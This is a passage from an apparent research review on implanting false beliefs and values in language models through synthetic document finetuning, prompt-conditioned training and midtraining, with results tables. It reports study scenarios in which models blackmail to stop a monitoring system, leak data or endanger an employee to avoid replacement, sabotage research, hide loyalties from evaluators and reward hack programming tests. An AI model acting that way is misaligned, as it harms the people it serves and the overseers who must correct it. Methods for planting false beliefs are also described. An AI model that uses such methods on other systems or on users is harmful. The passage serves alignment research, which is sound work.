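They compared SDF with the best of their 20 system prompts and with AlphaEdit, which edits a fact directly in the weights. AlphaEdit starts with a sentence such as "The optimal temperature for cake baking is 350°F" and a new ending, 450°F. It changes a weight matrix so that the activations at the last token of the subject lead to the new ending. This resembles the rank-1 change b(a · x), where a detects the subject and b supplies the answer.

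AlphaEdit did consistently poorly, partly because it suits simpler facts. The researchers had to break each description into single sentences. A short sentence, such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%", doesn't identify the amendment. A longer sentence can identify it, but the activations at the end of a long phrase also carry information about the rest of the phrase, so the edit attaches to the wording as well as the subject. More rewordings of each claim did not help. AlphaEdit may well do better on the short substitutions these methods usually make, such as changing the capital of France to Rome.

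In practical tasks that tested whether the model uses the claim, prompted models and SDF models both consistently relied on the false claims, except the egregious ones. This is more impressive for SDF, because the training documents look nothing like a request to write software. Although the documents were all in English, the SDF models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

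One example casts some doubt on the scoring of these tests. The claim was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, and the models had to estimate the yearly tuition revenue of certain graduate programmes in psychology and finance. The SDF model cited the invented research and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also mentioned the theory, but its estimate was $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from the AlphaEdit model, which ignored the theory. A judge could therefore give credit for a mention that had no effect on the answer. These are single replies, so they don't show how often this happens, but comparing the estimates would be an easy check.

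The methods produced different results when the researchers challenged the models. In August 2022, voters in Kansas rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. The researchers implanted the false claim that it had passed by 52% to 48%. After the warning about false fine-tuning, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model answered that voters had rejected it. When the researchers asked for the error in a passage containing the false result, the prompted model identified that result as the error. The SDF model made a confused point about a six-week abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

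Across the claims, the warning reduced belief only slightly in SDF models but substantially in prompted ones. SDF models also usually kept their position through the four-turn debate, and often tried to persuade their opponent. The exceptions were mostly egregious claims.

SDF looked less effective when tested with probes. On the ordinary truth probe, both SDF and prompting did well for most claims outside the egregious class. But stricter probes, run on a smaller Llama model, detected most of the false claims that SDF had implanted. They missed only the most plausible ones, which were all of the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Most of the implanted claims therefore still differed detectably from real knowledge, even though SDF models usually defend such claims.

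### Why prompting fails under challenge

A prompt adds the false claim to the input but does not change the weights, which still encode the true one. If a user just asks for a recipe, the prompt is the most specific guidance, so the model follows it. If the model is told to answer from common sense, it relies more on the knowledge in its weights. SDF changes those weights, so the same instruction can produce the implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues did not test this mechanism directly, but it fits the results.

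It also suggests that the SDF models resisted doubt more than evidence. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the real facts, their belief in the false claims fell substantially. In the reverse test, the researchers gave the original model a search result that supported the false claim. For most classes of claim, it abandoned its correct belief about as readily as the SDF models had abandoned their false ones.

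This comparison is useful because it includes real knowledge as a control. Models seem to give up implanted beliefs about as easily as genuine ones when shown evidence against them, which is what we'd expect if SDF had worked. That is still a problem for anyone who wants the belief to last, since an assistant with web access could find the usual temperature for baking cakes in a single search.

### Why the gravity claim stays brittle

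Doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force of gravity to a quarter under an inverse square law and to an eighth under an inverse cube law. Planets could not keep stable orbits under an inverse cube law. The false claim that gravity follows one therefore conflicts with most of astronomy and many worked problems in physics, whereas a false claim about a golfer's career conflicts with a few news stories.

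Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This probability predicted SDF's success fairly well, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted it much less well.

Implanting egregious claims also requires more varied data. In one experiment, the researchers kept the number of training steps fixed but repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones. Belief in one egregious claim dropped from 80% to 50%, while belief in more plausible claims hardly fell.

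This may be why the model that solved physics problems with the cube law also identified the law as false when asked to criticise it. Training on twenty million tokens could be enough to make the model usually apply the cube law to physics problems without erasing what it learned in pretraining, and a request to find errors may lead it to use that earlier knowledge. If so, an egregious claim implanted by SDF is much like a claim in a prompt.

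### What the documents need

Slocum and colleagues varied the documents to see which features mattered. The earlier comparison with paraphrases showed that diversity matters mainly for tests of whether a model can apply a fact more widely. A recipe, a safety manual and an equipment budget each apply the temperature differently, so a model trained on all three gets practice at using it.

To compare consistency with realism, they started with poor documents that were vague, contradicted the description of the false world and contained placeholders. They then had Claude revise the documents, targeting one fault at a time. Making the documents agree with the description, or state its contents more directly, strengthened the model's belief a lot. Making them more realistic helped much less. One round of general revision helped, but a second made no difference or slightly reduced belief.

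The apparent authority of the sources also had little effect, whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered some scores, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

Belief in the implanted fact usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Synthetic conversations worked about as well as articles, as long as the training loss covered both the user's messages and the assistant's replies.

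In the same experiments, even a rank-1 LoRA addition, which changes each weight matrix along a single direction, could implant a claim given enough training. After one pass through the data, belief was much weaker than with the usual rank of 64, but after ten passes it was strong.

This is mildly encouraging for steering. But a rank-1 change can depend on the input, unlike a constant steering vector, and nobody has shown that subtracting average activations would find a direction that works as well.

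In models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in the facts implanted by SDF stayed level or grew as the models got larger. Llama 3 70B had the highest scores, but the researchers had developed the procedure on that model, so its scores may partly result from tuning the procedure to it.

### Documents that deny their own claims

Realism matters so little that a model can learn a claim from documents that warn against it. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that the document was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. A longer version also pointed out the specific errors. Both notices reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in other claims. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily recognised that they were false.

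Researchers call this negation neglect. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) also found it with fiction. Models trained on documents labelled as fictional at the start and end identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time.

The training loss offers a possible explanation. Adding a 30-token warning to a 500-token document still leaves 500 tokens that treat the claim as true, and the model can lower its loss on those tokens by making 450°F more likely. In principle, it could learn to predict 450°F only after a warning, just as it learns to predict cakes after a tag. But predicting cakes everywhere would raise the loss on the web pages, whereas predicting the wrong oven temperature would raise it on very few of them. If this explanation is right, adding documents that give the correct temperature without a warning should make the warnings more effective.

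The form of the denial also seems to matter. In informal experiments posted on LessWrong, gabeorosan found that models mostly ignored a plain statement that a document was false. Belief fell significantly when the document was attributed to a known fiction author, or when a credible expert disputed the claim at about the same length. These cues probably resemble pretraining text more than a plain denial does. The finding that sources hardly matter was about sources who supported the claim, so it need not conflict with this result.

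Slocum and colleagues found that their instruction to pretend prevented belief when used in training conversations, but was less effective at the top of a document. Penman instead trained a module called Goggles, which edits the gradients (the calculated adjustments to the weights) during fine-tuning to try to make the model treat what it reads as fiction.

### Effects on other beliefs

One small experiment used linear probes to test whether implanting a false belief about cakes changes the related beliefs it should and leaves the rest alone. It used two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. After training on false baking advice, the probes' average probability for the implanted claim rose from 0.27 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.09 to 0.47 in the larger one. For statements that the advice made more likely but did not strictly imply, the probability rose by 0.27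 in the smaller model and fell by 0.02 in the larger one.

The smaller model also changed its treatment of control statements, such as one about how long sloths can hold their breath, while the larger model mostly did not. So the smaller model changed more of the beliefs that should have changed, but also more that should have stayed the same. This is weak evidence of a general effect of model size, because the experiment used only two models and 20 statements in each group.

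Training on false claims also seemed to damage the model's general representation of truth. In the original 8B model, the probe's average probability was 0.88 higher for obvious truths than for obvious falsehoods. After training on three false claims, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78. However, training on mathematics problems also reduced the gap, to 0.75, so unfamiliar text may be enough to cause the change even when it is true.

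Documents may be less effective at changing attitudes. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's sentiment on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. Training on liberal or conservative conversations did affect a practical task, a test of gender bias, but the model's views shifted less on questions further from the training topics.

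This doesn't necessarily conflict with SDF's success on practical tasks. A model writing a program for a smart oven has to choose a temperature, so it has to use one belief or another. But a model can know a lot about the harms of factory farming and still complete a task without acting on that knowledge.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

Ordinary SDF requires a new training run for each claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to produce one model that would believe any statement inside a special tag in its prompt. They call the method prompt-conditioned SDF.

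Each training text began with a fact inside the tag and continued with a document written as if the fact were true. The loss covered only the document. The main training set had about 500 documents for each of 1,025 facts. It included some true facts, so that the tag would not come to signal that a fact was false, and ordinary conversations in which the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant. To test the model, Sutradhar and Roger put a new false fact in the tag and used the model as a normal assistant.

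They define the belief rate as the share of replies that act on the fact without naming the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's belief rate was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Beyond the first 100 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1 on average.

When the original model went along with a fact, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from, so the low starting rate does not mean that it rejected 91% of the facts. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, the share of replies that acted on a new fact, with or without naming the source, rose from 30% to 57%. The share that acted on it without naming the source rose from 8% to 32%. Training changed both how often the model used the facts and how often it gave the source, but only the first is clearly a matter of belief.

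Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on a fact without mentioning the tag. This raised the belief rate to about the level of ordinary SDF on some tests. But it also trained the model directly on their main measure, and a model could earn the reward just by learning not to mention the tag, as they acknowledge.

They therefore also examined the activations, using a tool called a Jacobian lens that translates them into words. In the original model, the lens produced words such as "false" and "wrong" when the tag contained a false fact. In the trained model, these words were about as rare as they were for true facts. This is some evidence that the model had stopped treating the fact as false, though the lens would miss any doubt it cannot translate into such words.

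When a user challenged the model by asking whether it was sure and then citing authoritative sources against it, the new method held up better than an ordinary prompt but still worse than SDF on that particular fact. Results were weakest for egregious claims and for events after the cutoff.

Prompt-conditioned SDF had one clear advantage over ordinary SDF, which made models trained on a single fact worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, such as the "Ondari River". The prompt-conditioned model kept most of this ability. The damage from ordinary SDF did not show up in scores on three standard exams, including MMLU, which stayed about the same for both kinds of SDF.

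The method combines prompting and training. Training makes the model generally inclined to believe the tag, and the prompt supplies the fact, so a researcher can remove the fact by deleting one line, much like switching off a steering vector. It isn't yet clear that the method is worth the extra effort, because in early tests on scenarios for detecting misbehaviour, the tag did not clearly outperform the same text in an ordinary system prompt.

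### Whether an implanted belief guides later learning

A belief can also affect what a model learns next. When a model learns to reward hack, it sometimes starts to misbehave in unrelated situations too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. An inoculation prompt, a statement during training that hacking is acceptable in this case, can prevent this, though the model still learns to hack. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether a belief implanted before this training would have the same effect.

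1. They generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find and fix flaws. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these and an equal share of ordinary pretraining documents, with a masked tag and a rank-64 LoRA addition.
2. They tested the belief with direct questions, related tasks and challenges, and also asked the model to judge examples of its own reward hacking. It was more favourable to hacking than the original model on every test.
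3. They used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. An honest solution would fail, but a program could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by returning the expected answers from a list. The prompt contained hints about these tricks.
4. They tested the model for misbehaviour elsewhere. In one scenario, it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. They averaged these two results with eight scores from an automated audit.

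For comparison, they ran the same reinforcement learning on models that had not seen the documents, with and without an inoculation prompt. They also trained some models on a version of the problems repaired to prevent hacking.

The documents failed to protect the model. Five runs without documents or inoculation had misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36, while four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55. If the documents had made no difference, the probability that those four runs would have the highest scores is 1/126 (there are 126 ways to pick four runs out of nine), or 0.8%. Models with an inoculation prompt and no documents scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

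Prompting therefore succeeded here where SDF failed, the reverse of what happened when researchers challenged false claims. However, the prompt had the advantage of being present throughout the reinforcement learning. The results of the belief tests in step 2, most of which Jose and Stastny adapted from Slocum and colleagues, did not indicate that the documents would fail.

SDF influences later learning in some cases. Jose and Stastny wrote another 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers prefer consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. After training on these documents and then the same reinforcement learning, the model gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Neither step had much effect alone. The researchers conclude that, at this scale, SDF can create a new association but does not easily override an old one, such as the link between hacking and bad behaviour.

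This is plausible and fits the brittleness of the gravity claim, but the two experiments differ in other ways. Giving a consequentialist reason is a much smaller change than refraining from blackmail. The documents about acceptable hacking also made the model more misaligned in the blackmail scenario before any reinforcement learning. The groups still differed when that scenario was left out (p = 0.016), so it can't fully explain the difference.

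Jose and Stastny favour another possibility, that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment despite their positive message. Training a model on neutral documents about reward hacking would help separate the effect of the topic from that of the message. The experiment also covers only one model and one set of programming problems, and training all the weights on many more documents might give a different result.

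## Experiments that teach values during pretraining and midtraining

A model can learn a false fact, such as a wrong oven temperature, from documents alone, but a value has to show in the model's choices. Most experiments on values therefore have two stages. Researchers first train a model on documents about the value, usually before it has learned to act as an assistant. They then train it as an assistant, often with demonstrations that fit the value. The documents have worked if the model chooses differently from one that had the same assistant training without them. Jose and Stastny's documents about reward hacking failed a similar test, but their model was already an assistant when they trained it on the documents.

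### Text about AI in the pretraining data

Pretraining data contain a lot of writing about AI, including novels in which computers turn on their crews and research papers on how models might deceive their developers. A model that learns to predict such behaviour from an AI might produce it when its prompt describes it as an AI.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. One trained on ordinary data, mostly from the web. For another, the researchers filtered out most text about AI, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

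The test has 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from evaluators. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from textbook chapters. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any assistant training.

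| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The second column of figures is more convincing, because the good documents worked just as well on situations they did not describe. The evidence that bad documents do harm is weaker. Random guessing would score 50%, so rates of 45% and 51% are both close to chance, and the bad documents had no effect on the second set of questions. The filtered model's results suggest that ordinary writing about AI does some harm, but adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones.

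Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same assistant training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. With a system prompt describing a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained with good documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained with ordinary data. Oddly, the model trained with bad documents also did better than the one trained with ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in later training.

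Adding the documents late in training worked about as well as including them throughout. One model had about 5.5 billion tokens of good documents spread through its training. Another had only 500 million, mixed with the same amount of earlier data in a final stage that made up about 1% of the total. After assistant training, the first model chose the bad action 13.2% of the time and the second 15.2%. Each model was trained only once, so the two-point gap could easily be chance. A full training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip for training AI, so adding the documents to an existing model saves a lot of computing.

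The good documents lowered the average score on seven tests of ability from 0.49 to between 0.45 and 0.47. Tice and colleagues reasonably call this average drop minimal, but the model trained on the documents throughout fell from 0.66 to 0.55 on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense where guessing would score 0.50.

### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of these documents, then trained it to reason about mathematics, code and other subjects. It left out safety training so that nothing else would push the model towards good behaviour. Separate runs used the good documents, the bad documents or no documents.

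The three models ranked in the expected order on the questions from Tice and colleagues, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents usually had similar effects, and both models did at least as well as the one trained on neither. The model trained on bad documents did better than the one trained on good documents on one benchmark of concern for human well-being. The models' average scores did not differ significantly when they worked as agents, carrying out tasks with tools.

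OpenAI tentatively suggests that both kinds of document make the model more sensitive to questions of safety, so that later training improves its behaviour faster. That would also explain the odd result in the smaller models. It cannot be the full explanation, because the good documents did far better than the bad ones on the original test. Still, some of the benefit of a document about a value may come from its topic, whatever the document says about how to behave.

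### One set of demonstrations, two values

In these experiments, later training works against what the documents teach. Li and colleagues instead use documents to determine how a model interprets the demonstrations it is trained on afterwards. They call the method model spec midtraining because the documents discuss the developer's Model Spec.

Li and colleagues' simplest experiment uses the transcripts in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. They wrote two specs that endorse such tastes, one because the assistant favours affordable things and the other because it favours American ones. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first spec and another on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both copies on the same transcripts.

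The two models gave different answers to questions unrelated to cheese. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Because both models were trained on the same cheese transcripts, the difference must come from the documents. Models trained on the documents and some general assistant data, but not the transcripts, showed the values less strongly than models trained on both the documents and the transcripts. Li and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds, more than most experiments in this area use.

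A plausible explanation is that the documents link liking cream cheese with a broader value. The model can then lower its loss on the fine-tuning transcripts by strengthening that value, which also affects other choices. Without the documents, learning a list of cheeses may be easier than learning the value.

### Demonstrations that never mention the test

Li and colleagues also tried the method on behaviour that worries developers. In the test, the model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data or endangering an employee. The demonstrations were ordinary one-question conversations without tools or threats of replacement.

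| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The documents helped the first model enormously and the second modestly, since demonstrations with written reasoning already worked well for the second. The demonstrations were very different from the test, but the documents were closer to it. Li and colleagues wrote the spec to address self-preservation, using Buddhist ideas about impermanence and arguments about why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The result therefore shows that a model can act on a principle it learned from an essay. It is weaker evidence that a general document about good character would prevent a failure its writers had not thought of.

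Another experiment kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. Documents plus demonstrations beat demonstrations alone at every size. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer if the demonstrations had no written reasoning, and 10 times fewer if they did. These ratios don't count the documents, so the reduction in total training is smaller.

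With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions had almost stopped taking harmful actions, so the test could no longer distinguish them. The documents might have helped on a harder test, or their benefit might really disappear when a developer has plenty of good demonstrations. Li and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They ran this experiment with only one seed.

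The content of the spec also matters. Li and colleagues compared a spec of five bare rules with two longer versions of equal length, one that explained the reasons for the rules and one that added detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

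### Documents compared with questions and answers

A developer could put the same content into conversations instead of documents, as in demonstration fine-tuning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared the two formats using compassion for animals, a value that ordinary assistant training hardly addresses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on either about 2,500 documents or about 2,500 questions with compassionate answers. Their test has 26 questions on subjects such as farming and urban planning, and a language model grades each answer on criteria such as whether it offers a less harmful alternative.

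The model trained on documents scored 76.8% and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%, but the comparison is very uneven. The documents were much longer, and the loss for the questions and answers covered only the assistant's replies, so the first model learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second from 0.19 million. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they cannot attribute the gap to format. Slocum and colleagues found that conversations implanted facts about as well as articles did if the loss covered the user's messages too.

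Most of the advantage then disappeared when the researchers trained both models on unrelated instructions.

| Unrelated examples | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The model trained on questions and answers improved with further training on data unrelated to animals. Some of its final score must therefore reflect general skill at answering questions, and the figures don't measure how much compassion either model kept. An otherwise untouched model trained on the same 5,000 examples would be a useful comparison.

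Models trained on the animal documents, which never mentioned people, also showed more compassion towards humans than models trained on documents about urban density, both before and after further training. This comparison rules out the possibility that any set of policy documents would have the same effect.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared the formats more closely. They wrote documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and had Claude write a question for each, with a lightly reworded version of the document as the answer. Training on the documents led to better scores on recall tests than training on the question-answer pairs, and made the model less likely to make things up about the constitution. On open-ended questions about values, the documents were only slightly better.

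Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns most of its facts from documents during pretraining, and that conversations mostly teach it how an assistant uses those facts. Training on conversations that contain new claims could therefore teach the model that the assistant makes things up. If so, documents are suited to teaching the knowledge involved in a value, such as the contents of the charter or constitution, but there is less reason to expect them to be better than conversations at changing behaviour.

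### Attaching the value to the assistant

A model can learn that kindness to animals is good policy without learning that it should be kind itself. Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested this with two sets of 5,400 documents. One set presented concern for animal welfare as good practice, while the other claimed that AI assistants naturally come to care about other species because they are trained to be helpful and honest. The second set made the model noticeably more compassionate.

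Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also seems to reduce harmful behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They think the model treats such a scenario as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned about fictional AIs in pretraining. To change those expectations, they trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories in which an AI follows the constitution, then gave it general assistant training. The stories did not focus on blackmail or sabotage, but the model misbehaved significantly less in scenarios where it could do either.

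A larger set of constitution documents and stories lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments, adding 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories show an AI handling self-criticism or a difficult conversation well. The researchers don't know whether that emphasis matters, or whether any stories about a kind AI would work.

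The training still did not fully instil the value. The model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what it thinks itself. This gap persisted after fine-tuning on high-quality replies that followed the constitution, and Claude Opus 4.5 has it too.

Demonstrations can also be effective if they include good reasons. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios like those in the test. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant gives thoughtful advice to a user with an ethical dilemma was equally effective, even though the AI in them never faces a temptation itself. These rates come from a different starting model and a wider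 set of scenarios than the 65% and 19% blackmail rates, so they don't show that demonstrations are better than documents.

### Keeping a value through reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a value than training on a few thousand unrelated examples, because the model can discover rewarded behaviour that nobody demonstrated. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One received only general fine-tuning. The other three were first trained on the constitution documents, then received either general fine-tuning, examples of harmless behaviour, or conversations about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

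Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the versions that behaved better at the start kept their lead throughout, both in avoiding bad behaviour and in showing actively good behaviour. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning does not automatically erase a value. However, the rewards favoured much the same behaviour as the documents, so nothing in the training pushed the model away from it. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack where hacking is rewarded.

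### What 164 examples can undo

Baines and colleagues looked for the conditions under which this kind of training fails. Their invented trading world lets them control exactly how much the later training supports each value. Under the charter, a crew must be skilled enough for the voyage, have any required speciality and have completed fewer than three voyages that week. Among the crews that qualify, the one with the fewest voyages that year gets the voyage, with further rules for ties. The charter's rules don't involve price, so the researchers can make the fair crew cheap or expensive.

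They trained each model in three stages:

1. Midtraining on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, with an equal amount of ordinary text. Other models had documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and control models had only ordinary text.
2. General assistant training on 100 million tokens.
3. Fine-tuning with LoRA on 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and profit favour the same crew.

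They then gave the models new cases in which the charter and profit favour different crews. After training on 190 million tokens of documents, GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion weights, followed the charter 90% of the time. The version trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This repeats the cheese result in a larger model and a more complicated task.

In the next experiment, the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations with cases in which the dispatcher violates the charter by picking the cheapest crew. The table shows how often each model then followed the charter.

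| Model and amount of midtraining | Charter documents, no conflicting examples | Charter documents, 164 conflicting | Control, no conflicting examples | Control, 164 conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, 50M tokens | 65% | 9% | 22% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 190M tokens | 75% | 5% | 43% | 10% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 190M tokens | 90% | 13% | 37% | 5% |

On the two Gemma models, the documents made no useful difference once the conflicting examples were there. It seems astonishing that 2% of the demonstrations could do this, but that percentage is a little misleading. Suppose we treat the two values as rival explanations of the data:

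log-odds of charter over profit = starting log-odds + evidence from the demonstrations

Demonstrations where the charter and profit call for the same reply give no evidence about which value to follow. Only the 164 conflicting examples provide that evidence, and all of them favour profit.

Even so, the documents had less influence than this formula predicts. In the GLM control model, the conflicting examples changed the ratio of charter choices to profit choices from 37:55 to 5:92, a fall of about 2.5 in log-odds. The same fall would have taken the charter model from 90:7 to roughly even, but its ratio dropped to 13:82. So the examples seem to have undone some of what the documents taught, as well as outweighing it. This is a rough calculation based on one training run per model.

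The opposite experiment had a smaller effect. With 164 examples favouring the charter, the model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. It still chose that crew more often than the charter's, which it picked 38% of the time, although Baines and colleagues describe this result as a reversal too.

In ordinary conversation, the charter models trained with and without the conflicting examples showed about equal knowledge of the rules, and both gave answers that favoured following rules over making a profit. But as the fair crew became more expensive, the model trained without conflicting examples kept following the charter, while the other increasingly abandoned it. A developer who only asked the second model about its values would have missed this difference.

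The researchers also tried prompting versions of Gemma 3 27B that had been midtrained with charter documents. A prompt that named the charter and reminded the model to follow it had no significant effect, but listing the rules in the prompt did help. The model still needed the rules in its prompt after 190 million tokens of midtraining.

### Rules that no demonstration covers

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach rules that the demonstrations leave out. The demonstrations always followed the charter, but two of its seven rules for choosing crews never affected the outcome. These were the weekly limit and a tie-break that favours crews with more deferrals in the current quarter. Both rules appeared in the midtraining documents.

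The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the charter documents. On the two rules that were not demonstrated, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. GLM improved substantially but still did not follow these two rules reliably.

About half of the charter documents contained worked examples, such as a memo that compares four crews and shows which should get the voyage. Such examples are close to demonstrations. Replacing the examples for the two undemonstrated rules with general descriptions reduced the improvement in both models. Another experiment, on Gemma 3 12B, removed the worked examples of every rule from the documents and used only demonstrations in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. The model then made the charter choice 37% of the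 time, compared with 65% with the worked examples and 22% for the control.

This helps explain why the other studies succeeded. The documents from Tice and colleagues describe an AI choosing a good action in a particular situation, and the stories from Kutasov and colleagues show an AI character making decisions. If much of the effect comes from such scenes, the documents are partly demonstrations in a different format. They would still be useful because writing a story about a rare emergency is easier than staging one, but they can only cover emergencies that someone has thought of.

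The results for the invented Python 4 were worse. Baines and colleagues put eight of its rules in the documents and demonstrated four of them in fine-tuning. As fine-tuning went on, the models followed the demonstrated rules more and the other four less. Those four included writing AND in capitals and putting underscores in large numbers. Perhaps the models learned from the demonstrations that Python 4 looks like ordinary Python apart from the demonstrated features, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

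### Changing the method of later training

Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning in place of the demonstrations, again on cases where the charter and profit agree. They used a different model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, and added the weight changes from midtraining to a version that already worked as an assistant. After ordinary demonstrations, the model trained on charter documents led the control by 34%, although the full results table lists the lead as 20 points. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, it led by only 8%, and both models preferred the cheapest crew.

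When the models could reason before answering, the charter documents moderately raised the rate of charter choices before any reinforcement learning, and this gain shrank slightly afterwards. In its reasoning, the charter model sometimes quoted phrases from the documents and used the rules to narrow the choice, then chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some rules or was ignoring them.

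One possible reason is that profit is easier to calculate. The charter requires a series of checks in the right order, while profit requires adding up each crew's charges and picking the lowest total. If both methods earn the same reward when carried out correctly, reinforcement learning will favour the one the model gets right more often. The same could happen to any value that is harder to apply than a rival that usually gives the same answer.

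### Amount and mixture of data

More documents help up to a point. With demonstrations on which the two values agreed, Gemma 3 12B followed the charter 18% of the time after 1 million tokens of midtraining, 39% after 5 million, 49% after 19 million and 65% after 50 million. The control models followed it between 18% and 29% of the time. Even 50 million tokens had no effect on Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model. Increasing GLM-4.5-Air's midtraining from 190 million tokens to a billion left its rate at about 90%.

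The extra documents gave little protection against conflicting examples. After the 164 conflicting examples, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 17% of the time with a billion tokens of midtraining, compared with 13% with 190 million. Changing the demonstrations had a far larger effect than changing the amount of midtraining. Most of the benefit of midtraining disappeared when 10% of the demonstrations favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest fitted both.

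There is less evidence about how much ordinary text to mix with the documents. The value documents made up about 1% of the training data for Tice and colleagues' main models and half for Baines and colleagues' charter models, while OpenAI used only value documents. The studies differ in too many other ways to show which proportion is best. The model that writes the documents may also matter. Using the same instructions, Brazilek and Tidmarsh got a compassion score of 46.7% with documents written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 38.4% with documents written by Claude Haiku 4.5, but they trained only one model on each set.

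As a side effect, midtraining in the charter experiments made the models' preferences less consistent and led them to refuse harmless requests somewhat more often. Their MMLU scores hardly changed.

### Whether the studies disagree

Differences in what the later training rewarded help explain why midtraining seems to teach a value in some experiments and not in others.

| Study | Later training | What happened to the value |
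|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Demonstrations that fit the documents | It spread to new situations |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Rewards for harmless behaviour | The lead persisted |
| Tice and colleagues | General training with some safety examples | Most of the effect persisted |
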